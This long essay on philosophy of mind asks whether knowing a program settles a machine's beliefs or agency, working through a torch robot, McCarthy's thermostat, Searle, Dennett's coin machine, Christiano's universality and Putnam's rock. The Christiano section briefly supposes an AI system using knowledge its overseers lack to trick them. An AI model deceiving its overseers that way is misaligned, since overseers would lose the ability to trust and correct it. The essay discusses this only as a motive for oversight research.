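# Does Knowing an Algorithm Settle Whether a System Has Beliefs or Is an Agent?

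## What it would mean for an algorithm to settle a belief

People attribute beliefs, goals and decisions to one another, to animals and to machines. With a machine, someone may also have the complete program. Philosophers of mind and researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are) disagree about whether that person already knows what the machine believes and whether it is an agent. Some think so, while others think the program leaves both questions open until someone defines belief and agency.

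A simple robot illustrates the problem. It stands at the top of a cellar stair, beside a hook with a torch on it. The cellar lamp starts off, and each click of a distant switch turns it on or off. The robot has no view of the lamp, but its microphone picks up the clicks. It holds the torch when the number of clicks so far is even and hangs it on the hook when the number is odd, so it holds the torch exactly when the cellar is dark. An engineer with the source code can predict what the robot will do at every moment, for any sequence of clicks, without deciding whether the robot believes after the third click that the lamp is lit.

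### Two programs for one robot

More than one program would produce this robot's behavior. Each can be written as a Moore machine, which *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses to model an agent. A Moore machine has a set of internal states X, a readout function r: X → A that gives the action for each state, and an update function u: X × S → X that gives the next state from the current state and the sensor input. Here are two such machines.

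| | Flip program | Tally program |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... |
| Starting state | 0 | 0 |
| After a click | x becomes 1 − x | n becomes n + 1 |
| After silence | no change | no change |
| Holds the torch | when x = 0 | when n is even |

An *algorithm* is the step-by-step procedure by which a system turns its inputs and stored state into outputs. A *policy* is the function from input histories to actions, whatever procedure computes it. The two algorithms in the table have the same policy, which is to hold the torch after an even number of clicks. *Behaviour* is what a system does, including what it would do on inputs it never receives, and the policy describes it in full. *Structure* (or architecture) is how the algorithm is organised internally. For example, after 1,001 clicks the flip program stores a 1 and the tally program stores 1001. An engineer could overwrite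 1001 with 1003 without changing what the robot does, whereas the flip program has only one way to store "odd".

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the algorithm settles what a robot believes may mean any of these:

1. *Fixing.* The algorithm fixes the beliefs, so two systems with the same algorithm cannot differ in belief.
2. *Reading off.* Anyone who knows the algorithm can say what the system believes without a further definition of belief.
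3. *Dispensability.* Once the algorithm allows prediction, talk of belief is unnecessary.

An exact copy of the robot in a second house would show that they are separate. The clicks there come from the switch of a cellar pump, and a pair of rubber boots hangs on the hook. The copy holds the boots whenever the pump is off. The program, clicks and arm movements are the same in both houses.

Ada accepts only fixing. She thinks both copies believe the same thing after one click, perhaps "whatever clicks is now on", because they are the same inside. But she thinks people must agree on what a belief is before anyone can say whether a stored 1 counts as a belief. She also wants to keep the word "belief" because it lets her state what the flip program and the tally program have in common.

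Ben accepts only reading off. He thinks one robot plainly has a belief about a lamp and the other has one about a pump, and he would find it pedantic to be asked for a definition. He rejects fixing because he had to know which house he was in. He also rejects dispensability because he says a robot whose microphone misses a click is *mistaken*, and he cannot explain that word without referring to belief.

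Cleo accepts only dispensability. She thinks beliefs depend on surroundings and history, and that saying what they are would require a definition nobody has yet produced. But she thinks no engineer will ever need that definition, because engineers can predict every movement from the source code.

Ben's position is consistent only because reading off a belief can draw on facts beyond the program, though not on a further definition. If the claim were that the program alone is enough, it would entail fixing, since nobody can read different beliefs off identical programs.

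The doubt about fixing has serious defenders. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes in behaviour and in other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that this fits awkwardly with the idea that beliefs represent the world. Ruth Millikan and others hold that what a state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped it to do, so two states could have identical causal roles in two individuals and still differ in what they are about. Functionalists have three replies. They can deny that remote history matters. They can say that causal role makes a state a representation but does not fully settle what it represents, though this gives up part of functionalism. Or they can also count as "typical causes" those that operated on the individual when young, or on its ancestors. The first reply preserves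 fixing, at least if the causes and effects that count are those inside the machine, but the other two give it up.

Cleo's claim also comes in stronger forms. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland expect neuroscientists to drop the concept of belief altogether once their field matures, as chemists dropped phlogiston. Hard instrumentalists agree that there are no beliefs but keep using the word because it is useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a milder view, that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. It can be true that a country lies on the equator even though no line is marked on the ground.

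### Accounts of belief and of agency

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has when they take something to be true, even something as ordinary as there being a mug on the desk. They give three main accounts of what it is to have a belief.

Representationalists hold that a believer has something stored inside it with the right content and uses it in the right way to draw conclusions and choose means to ends. Jerry Fodor took the stored items to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Fred Dretske started from simpler parts, subsystems whose function is to enter a particular state only if a particular condition holds. Some marine bacteria, for example, have internal magnets that steer them down, away from oxygen they cannot tolerate. Dretske allowed that the magnets represent a direction but denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set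 of such systems and do not learn by association. The torch robot lacks full beliefs for the same reasons. Although Dretske defined belief by structure, he conceded that how rich the set must be is a boundary dispute about terminology.

Dispositionalists judge belief by what the believer is apt to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. On this account, the flip program and the tally program cannot differ in belief. The standard objection is that how a belief affects behaviour depends on the believer's desires and other beliefs. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. Many dispositionalists have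 therefore stopped trying to reduce belief to outward behaviour, and they include private reactions, such as *feeling* surprised, among the dispositions.

Interpretationists say that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of by attributing beliefs. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. We can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that its parts do what they are for (the design stance), or assume that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complicated from the first two stances but falls into patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and fairly accurately. He accepts that a good enough chess machine qualifies, even though its strategies are all in its program. So on his account, knowing a system's program does not by itself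 rule out its having beliefs. We need a separate argument to decide whether it would still have beliefs if nothing were complicated for the predictor, as with the Martians in his thought experiment.

Agency also has a standard account, which relies on belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is usually understood as a being that can act intentionally, a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions make it reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" rule out cases such as a man whose wish to drop a glass makes him so nervous that it slips.

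Even if the torch robot's stored 0 is a belief that the cellar is dark, the standard theory also requires a desire, and neither program contains a separate state that could be a wish for light. A single link from the stored state to the arm plays both roles. Most supporters of the standard theory are realists who require the right internal states with the right contents, so for them the robot is not an agent. An instrumentalist like Dennett will attribute the belief and the desire together if doing so helps prediction. Other philosophers think that simple organisms show a minimal agency without any representations, which would make the standard theory an account of one kind of agency among several.

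### Behavioural, structural and observer-relative definitions

People who agree in one of these disputes may disagree in another, so it helps to sort the proposed definitions by what a person must know to apply them.

A *behavioural definition* refers to policies alone, so it must apply equally to the flip program and the tally program. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one such definition, by MacDermott and colleagues. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming that it optimises that function. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

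A *structural definition* refers to a system's inner workings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* takes this approach, examining how an agent represents and uses its goal. Such a definition might require a *world model*, meaning information in the system from which one can compute how actions affect its environment. One of the two programs may meet a structural definition while the other doesn't, sometimes because of details that look trivial. For example, if the tally program writes its count in binary, the last digit is an exact copy of the flip program's single bit, but no digit is a copy if it writes the count in decimal.

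LawrenceC (2023), in *Behavioral and Mechanistic Definitions (Often Confuse AI Alignment Discussions)*, argues that behavioural definitions are easier to check than structural ones and work even for people who are confused about the thing being defined. When chemists thought that fire was the escape of phlogiston, their structural definition was false, but everyone could still identify fire as the hot orange stuff that cooks food. A correct structural definition is more useful, because it supports predictions about new circumstances. The phlogiston error is a reason to be wary of early structural definitions of belief.

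With an *observer-relative definition*, the answer depends partly on who describes the system and by what standard. Virgo and colleagues give a precise one, in which an observer chooses a "good set" G of the combinations of machine state and environment state that count as success. The machine is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of combinations that the machine and its environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the machine as having beliefs about its environment, where each internal state corresponds to a set of possibilities that the machine updates as inputs arrive.

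In the flip program, the belief assigned to a state depends on what the observer counts as success. Suppose one observer counts the robot as successful when it has the torch in a dark cellar and leaves it on the hook in a lit one. The pairs (0, dark) and (1, lit) then form a suitable R, because a click swaps one for the other and silence changes nothing. State 1 is then the belief that the lamp is lit. A second observer has the opposite standard, a torch for lit cellars only. The pairs (0, lit) and (1, dark) are just as stable, and now state 1 is the belief that the lamp is dark. The second observer has to suppose that the lamp was lit when someone switched the robot on, but that is a fact about the house that the source code does not contain. A third observer, who counts every combination as success, can take R to be all of them, which makes each state the empty belief that the lamp is either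 lit or dark.

So under the theorem, a great many machines have beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be trivial. Attribution is still not arbitrary, because an interpretation depends on regularities in the machine and its environment, and most interpretations anyone might invent would fail the test.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach an observer-relative conclusion by criticising behavioural and structural measures. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the missing cheese. They think this problem can be fixed. They are less hopeful about the problem of how specifically to describe a goal, which examining a system's internals does not remove.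 For example, a player might be trying to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness measures the fit between a formal model and the system it models. The problem of specificity seems a good argument that there is no unique answer to exactly which goal a system has, but a weaker argument that there is no difference between a player who is trying and one who is not.

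The choice among the three kinds of definition affects both Ada's claim and Ben's. A definition in terms of policies or inner workings makes fixing true, because the algorithm determines both. But fixing then relies on a definition, which is unnecessary according to reading off. An observer-relative definition makes fixing false unless everyone agrees on a standard beforehand.

### When no question is left

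Someone may understand all of this and still feel that it is an open question whether the robot *really* believes the lamp is lit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* that such a feeling can persist after every real question has been answered.

His example is a factory where a worker sorts blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, except that about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium. Nearly all blue eggs glow in the dark, whichever metal they contain. Is a blue egg containing palladium a blegg? It is better to treat it as a rube when choosing a bin, and as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow. Once the worker has checked its colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, deciding whether it is a blegg doesn't help with anything else.

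Yudkowsky explains why people would go on arguing by comparing two neural networks from *Neural Categories*, another essay on the same sorting task. The first connects every feature directly to every other, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. The second connects each feature only to a central unit, which uses fewer resources, runs faster and, he thinks, is closer to how a brain works. When every feature has a known value, the first network has no unit left to settle, but the second network's central unit can still vary. A person whose brain has the second design experiences this as an unanswered question about whether the object is a blegg. Even the sensible-sounding reply "it depends how you define it" comes from the second design, since it is about how to wire the central unit.

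For the torch robot the argument is persuasive, because anyone who knows the program, the house and the history of the lamp can answer every question about clicks, lamps and torches. But the argument works only if people have identified and answered all the questions the word was standing in for. In *Web of Connotations*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) points out that bleggs have a short list of features, whereas most of our concepts come with a web of associated properties that nobody has written out. He adds that a definition can be plainly wrong. One that makes a mobile phone a chair as soon as somebody sits on it has missed what people mean by "chair". A commenter replied that a biped the size of a hamster might find a phone an excellent chair. That is a fair point about whose purposes the word serves, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's main objection. Before anyone can declare the question about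 belief empty, they have to say what people use the word "belief" to find out, and that is a good part of the work of defining it.

### How exact a definition can be

Since 2018, researchers in agent foundations have argued over whether rationality and intelligence are more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is exactly mass times velocity. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. If belief resembles momentum, there could be a short rule that takes any program and returns its beliefs, but if it resembles fitness, there may be no such rule, however useful the concept is.

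One reply in that debate is that a concept doesn't have to be perfectly precise to be used in exact theories. Biologists have built mathematical models, such as the theory of kin selection, on the concept of fitness, and even momentum has no clear definition in some of the spacetimes that general relativity allows. On this view, the lack of a formula for belief is no reason to give up on theorems about it.

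*We Are Confused About Agency*, a later essay from the same research community, compares agency to biological life, which has common principles and hard limits but many different mechanisms. Its author doubts that a clean general theory exists for agents with limited computing power. A commenter disagreed, taking the known failures of the present theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, as signs that a better one remains to be found. The commenter later accepted that this objection assumes a clean theory of agents with limited computing power exists, and identified that assumption as the main point of disagreement.

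A definition can be rigorous without that theory. It has to state which facts it takes as input (a policy, a program, a setting, an observer's standard), and two people who apply it to the same facts have to get the same answer. These requirements are easy to meet. One definition that meets them is "A machine believes the lamp is lit when some single digit in its memory is 1 whenever the lamp is lit and 0 whenever it is dark, and that digit is now 1." Under this definition, the flip program can have the belief, and so can the tally program if it counts in binary, but not if it counts in decimal. Hardly anyone would accept this definition, because the way a machine writes its numbers should not decide what it believes.

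## Thermostats, coin machines and sorting programs

Saying what should decide a machine's beliefs is harder than agreeing that the way it writes its numbers shouldn't. This is hard even for mechanisms that anyone can understand completely. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a household thermostat, one of the simplest such mechanisms, can believe that the room is too cold.

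### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy's example thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it was. McCarthy allows it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people who describe the thermostat.

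He calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it *useful* when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, what it did or will do, or how to repair or improve it. He thinks ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even with people.

McCarthy agrees with Cleo that anyone with a complete listing of a program could find out what it will do by simulating the program and its surroundings, without any concept of belief. But he rejects Cleo's conclusion that an engineer with the source code never needs to mention beliefs, because people can rarely predict a program this way. They usually can't see the program's current state. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. Even a fast simulation covers one case at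 a time, whereas reasoning about the program's beliefs may lead to a general conclusion about what it does. Beliefs may also be easier to follow than the listing and closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. And sometimes the best way to describe how two programs differ is to say that they believe different things.

He took an example from his own central heating. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. But each guess suggested a different part of the house to check, and he could make both without knowing how any of the devices worked inside.

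Ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has little benefit. McCarthy admits that people can understand thermostats well without doing so, and that he ascribes beliefs to them partly to provoke readers who consider such talk sloppy. His better argument is about thermostats in general. One model may sense the temperature with a metal strip that bends and another with an electronic sensor, so a description of the mechanism fits only some of them, but all of them turn on the heat when they "believe" that the room is too cold. Even an engineer who knew every mechanism would want a way to say what the thermostats have in common, which is also Ada's reason for keeping the word "belief".

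### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy also wants to define belief. He writes B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B is a table that pairs each of three states with a sentence. He thinks no single formula can give the right B for every machine in every setting, so he proposes a condition on B, β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. He calls this a second-order structural definition. People can use it to criticise a proposed B, but not to find one.

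His criteria for a good B are deliberately loose:

- The beliefs include some of their own obvious consequences and are as consistent as possible.
- They change for a reason, such as an observation or an inference, and not too quickly.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- B contains no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.
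- A B that covers a family of machines is better than one that covers a single machine.

The thermostat does fairly well because its beliefs come from observation and don't conflict, and it acts on them to pursue its goal, though it does no reasoning. A stone that never changes or does anything gets no beliefs, because they would have nothing to explain. The rule about digits in the torch robot's memory does badly because it treats a tally program that counts in binary differently from one that counts in decimal. A rule that gave both programs the belief that the lamp is lit would cover more machines and explain just as much.

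If more than one B passes, McCarthy says that the machine believes p only if all the reasonably good Bs agree. He expects serious conflicts to be rare, and he compares finding a B to breaking a cipher. Nobody proves that a cipher's solution is unique, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

Like a very short message, a thermostat or a torch robot contains too little to fix a single interpretation. The torch robot's program doesn't determine whether a stored 1 means "lit" or "dark" unless we also know that the lamp was off at the start. In McCarthy's definition, that fact belongs to W, the world the machine is in. So although he defines belief by structure, he doesn't expect anyone to find a machine's beliefs from its structure alone.

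### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) took the claim that thermostats have beliefs as a sign that something had gone wrong in artificial intelligence. The paper is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which Searle is locked in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

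Searle says the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. He says openly that he is asserting this without argument, but he asks the reader to consider what it would take for the thermostat on the wall to have a real belief. The belief would need a content and conditions under which it was true, and it could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He adds that people wanted to learn from a science of the mind how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and that they couldn't learn this from it if McCarthy were right, because minds would be everywhere.

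Searle thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say things like "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature", and that the metaphor comes easily because tools are extensions of our own purposes. He later told a story about asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. In the version reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy lists three beliefs without hesitation, and Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage.

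McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him, since he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs is useful only when it is the best way for someone to express what they know about a system, and when the beliefs meet criteria like his. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, a parent can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child learns something true using ideas it already has. McCarthy (1983) later found an electric blanket maker doing the same thing. It warned customers that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and leave the bed too cold.

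He also defended including such a trivial case by comparing it to the numbers 0 and 1. People who only dealt with empty sets and sets of one thing would not need numbers, but leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system would make it worse.

The candle example is a good answer to the objection that minds would be everywhere, since nobody can fool a light switch this way. It also shows that the word "belief" adds a way to describe error to an account of the mechanism. When the candle is there, "the contact is open" is true, but "it thinks the room is too hot" lets us say that the thermostat is wrong.

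But the candle doesn't show that thermostats have beliefs in the sense in which people do, which is the claim Searle was attacking. By McCarthy's standard, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information as ascribing it to a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, complain to the landlord or worry about the pipes, depending on what else she thinks and wants. We expect a thermostat with the same belief only to send a signal to the furnace. The ascription therefore conveys only part of what it would convey about a person, and McCarthy doesn't say how much is enough.

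Searle's own test for beliefs is whether a system has causal powers equal to those of a brain. He leaves it to scientists to find out which materials have those powers. On this view, a system's algorithm doesn't determine whether it has any beliefs at all, because the same program could run in a brain and in a set of water pipes, and only the brain would have beliefs.

### A coin machine in Panama

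Another way to challenge fixing is to leave the material alone and change the surroundings. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a soft-drink machine, built in the United States, with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and it is natural to say that Q means "a US quarter is here now". The device is fairly reliable, but it rejects some good quarters, and certain worthless slugs also put it into state Q.

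We call the device a quarter detector and count the slugs as mistakes because the people who designed, built and own it want quarters, not because of anything in its mechanism. An engineer who looked only at the wiring could just as well call it a detector of quarters-or-slugs that works perfectly.

Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell US quarters from quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984. The machine still accepts the same coins, but different acceptances now count as errors.

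| Object inserted | What the device does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts it | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts it | error | correct |
| Slug of the right kind | accepts it | error | error |

Dennett asks when the change takes place. Suppose the machine has worked in the United States for ten years and its counter shows more than 1.4 million coins. He asks whether this record makes its first acceptance in Panama a mistake, a sort of force of habit. He agrees with Ruth Millikan that the answer depends on what the machine is there to do. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is already a correct detection of one, even if nobody reset the counter. If the machine got to Panama by accident, its acceptances mean nothing until somebody notices that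 it is useful and puts it to work.

If the device had beliefs, and if a belief includes what it is about, this case would be a counterexample to fixing. The example of the torch robot and its copy beside the cellar pump made the same point with two machines. This case uses only one, which rules out a hidden difference in wiring.

Ada, who accepts fixing, can reply that the state's content changed but the state itself did not. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, though nothing changes inside him, and the device's state came to be about quarter-balboas in the same way. Philosophers who like this reply often add that a state has a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. The narrow content of the device's state might be "an object with this size, weight and metal is here".

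The reply is correct about the mechanism, and anyone who only wants to predict which objects the device will accept can ignore the move to Panama. But if the device's states have only this narrow content, accepting a slug is not the mistake its owner takes it to be. A good slug passes every test the device applies, so "an object that passes these tests is here" is true of it.

Ada can say again that the device is mistaken if she chooses a different content, such as "the coin people want here has arrived", as she did for the torch robot with "whatever clicks is now on". The coin sentence means the same in both countries but is true of different coins, much as "it is raining here" means the same in Oslo and Rome. On this version, the algorithm fixes a rule for deriving the content from the surroundings. I think this is the best form of her reply, but the algorithm may not fix even the rule.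 Dennett points out that someone could use the device as a doorstop, and then there would be no coin it was supposed to accept.

So Ada can still claim that the algorithm fixes which state the device is in and what it will do next. But someone who asks what the device believes usually wants to know the content, which depends on which country the device is in and why it is there.

Most of Dennett's opponents would accept all this about drinks machines. Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that the states of such a machine have only *derived intentionality*, meaning they are about something only because of the people who make and use the machine. An encyclopaedia is about its subjects in the same way. Human thoughts, they say, have *original intentionality*, which doesn't come from anyone else. When Dennett brought up a coin machine in a discussion, Fodor called it irrelevant because its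 intentionality was only derived.

Dennett thinks the same rules apply to people. Suppose someone takes Jones, who is used to seeing horses, to a planet where there are only "schmorses", which look like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones looks at one, he could be wrongly thinking "horse" or rightly thinking "schmorse". Dennett's opponents insist that there is a fact about which of these Jones is thinking, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact here than in the case of the coin machine. McCarthy (1986) wrote to him that he had understood what separated the two of them from Searle.

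To weaken the contrast between people and machines, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a capsule until 2401. This person builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot must make its own plans while its owner sleeps, but however clever it is, all its purposes derive from the owner's. Dennett argues that people are in a similar position because they evolved as vehicles for the survival of their genes. On his argument, if having derived purposes prevents the robot from having real thoughts, it prevents people from having them too.

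The argument works well against anyone who thinks having a designer rules out real belief. It is less effective against Searle, who says an artefact could certainly think if it had a nervous system enough like ours. He denies that a program could be sufficient for thought, and the story of the robot doesn't address that.

### Does an adding program believe the rules of addition?

Paul Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, found a use for machine beliefs that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. He was working on ways for people to oversee AI systems, and worried that a system might understand something its overseers don't and use it to trick them. So he wanted a question-answering system, such as a well-organised team of people, that is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. To define "better informed", he had to say what any given computation believes.

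In the comments, a reader asked Christiano for a simple, transparent algorithm that has a belief. Another reader suggested that quicksort, a standard sorting program, believes that 5 is less than 6. Christiano pointed to the examples in his post, such as a program that draws conclusions from stored facts, but the first reader found those too opaque. Does a program that adds two numbers have a belief about the rules of addition? Does a program that converts GIF images to JPEGs have a belief about which format is better?

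McCarthy had already argued that many programs *use* a law of logic without believing it, because believing it requires a language that can express sentences about sentences. This suggests that an adding program uses the rules of addition but has no beliefs about them. McCarthy also prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs, which counts against saying that the converter has a favourite format. It makes the same conversion every time, so a favourite would explain nothing more.

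Christiano answered differently. He said that he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. Instead, he considers every reasonable *ascription procedure*, meaning every reasonable method of getting from a computation to a set of beliefs. He lists several:

- Put questions to the computation in a suitable code and treat its answers as its beliefs.
- Assume that it is trying to achieve something and work out what it must believe. If a chess program is trying to win, its move may show that it believes black wins a certain line of play.
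- Ask what its output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, then it "knows" that 113,327 is prime.
- Apply any of these to one part of the computation, or to its behaviour under one set of conditions.

If we attribute beliefs according to what an output depends on, quicksort believes that 5 is less than 6, because it would have put the two numbers in the other order if 6 were smaller. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this method precise, since it requires working out what would have happened if a truth of arithmetic had been false.

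The methods can give different answers. A chess program has beliefs about chess if we assume it is trying to win, and beliefs about people if we assume it is trying to play like a human. Christiano thinks that different methods would attribute different beliefs even to a single person, and he doesn't claim that there is one right answer about what that person "really" believes.

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. The overseer's are easy to find, because Christiano simply asks the overseer. Let 𝔼¹[X] be the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and let 𝔼²[X] be the estimate that an ascription procedure assigns to the computation. The comparison also needs a judge, whose own expectations are 𝔼. The overseer *dominates* the computation, from the judge's point of view, if

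𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of estimates. In other words, whatever the judge learns about the two sets, the judge goes on trusting the overseer's. If the overseer's estimate is about 30 and the computation's is about 50, the judge expects about 30.

Finally, the overseer has to dominate the beliefs that *every* reasonable procedure assigns to the computation. Christiano gives the overseer more resources for more complex computations, because no fixed overseer could keep up with all of them. He calls an overseer *ascription universal* if it succeeds for every computation.

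This is why Christiano doesn't worry about the file converter. Let X be 1 if it rains in Bergen tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a silly procedure declares that the converter is certain of rain, while the overseer, who has looked at the forecast, gives a probability of 0.3. The judge trusts the overseer, and learning of the converter's "belief" doesn't change the judge's estimate, because the procedure would have assigned that belief whatever the weather. Both sides of the equation are therefore 0.3. Beliefs that JPEG is the better format, or about which operations will please God (one of Christiano's own examples), are just as harmless. They don't make the overseer's task any harder, so nobody has to decide whether to allow them.

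The result is different when the program has computed something the overseer hasn't. Let X be 1 if 113,327 is prime and 0 otherwise. An overseer who hasn't checked might estimate X at 0.09, since about 9% of numbers around that size are prime. A program tries all the possible divisors, finds none and outputs 1. A judge who knows how the program works and hears both answers will be almost certain that the number is prime. The left side of the equation is then close to 1 while the right side is still 0.09, so the overseer fails. As a more transparent example, Christiano suggested a theorem prover that searches for proofs at random. Anyone can understand how it works, but it may still prove a theorem that the overseer doesn't know.

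The example also shows why the algorithm matters as well as its answers. Christiano notes that two computations may produce the same estimates, one by doing the calculation and the other because its author typed in a guess that happened to be right. The judge may trust only the first. So the overseer may dominate one computation and not the other, even though their outputs are identical.

One commenter objected that this is really *prescribing* beliefs. Real agents are not perfectly rational, so anyone who infers beliefs from outputs must first assume something about how the agent goes wrong, and that assumption then determines the beliefs. This objection is serious for anyone who claims to have found what a machine truly believes, but less serious for Christiano, who never relies on a single interpretation. He and McCarthy both allow for several good ones. McCarthy says that a machine believes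 something only if all the good interpretations agree, which makes sense for someone who wants to avoid saying anything false about the machine. Christiano is instead concerned with preparing the overseer for each interpretation, a sensible approach if the fear is of missing something.

### Interpretations that do the work themselves

Christiano's approach depends on the word "reasonable", which he calls the biggest source of informality in his definition. Without it, we could also interpret the file converter by testing whether any given number n is prime and saying that the converter believes the result. The converter would then count as having perfect knowledge of prime numbers, which no overseer with limited computing power could match, even though it only changes image formats.

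Christiano's rule of thumb is that the ascription mustn't do the "hard work" itself. He has no exact version of the rule, and he is unsure how to treat a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. We could say that the program has extensive beliefs about them. But someone has to get from the positions of atoms to facts about two people, and it is hard to say whether that person is finding the program's beliefs or producing them.

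Searle raised a similar problem about his stomach. He said that it processes information at some level of description, and that an interpreter is free to treat its inputs and outputs as data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states).

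Suppose the flip program receives a click every minute for six minutes, so that it goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A rock lies in the sun for the same six minutes. Its exact physical condition is never the same twice, so we can label its conditions in those minutes r₁ to r₆. We define "state 0" as r₁, r₃ or r₅, and "state 1" as r₂, r₄ or r₆. Under this definition the rock also goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the laws of physics ensure that each condition leads to the next. With a different grouping, the rock would implement a different automaton. If running the right program were enough for a belief, the rock would have that belief too.

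Putnam accepted that a rock, which has no microphone or arm, can't implement an automaton that receives inputs and produces outputs. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If so, nobody could say that a torch robot runs the flip program rather than a four-state program that counts clicks in fours and has the same policy. Structural definitions would then draw no distinctions that behavioural definitions don't.

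McCarthy's criteria exclude this rock even though it changes all the time, unlike his stone, which they excluded because it never changed. Putnam's grouping of the rock's conditions fits one rock for six minutes, and McCarthy prefers an account that covers a family of machines. McCarthy also wants beliefs to come from observation and lead to action.

David Chalmers gave a more direct reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A program also specifies what would happen in cases that never arise. If there had been no click in the third minute, the flip program would have stayed where it was, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this. Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to follow the program's rules for all possible states and inputs, including those that never occur. He notes that this isn't enough for automata without inputs, because a rock with a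 clock and a dial attached could still implement all of them if its physical states were grouped cleverly enough. So he also requires each part of the program's state, such as each digit in a string, to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the program prescribes. Ordinary rocks don't meet this condition for any complicated program, though they implement a few trivial ones.

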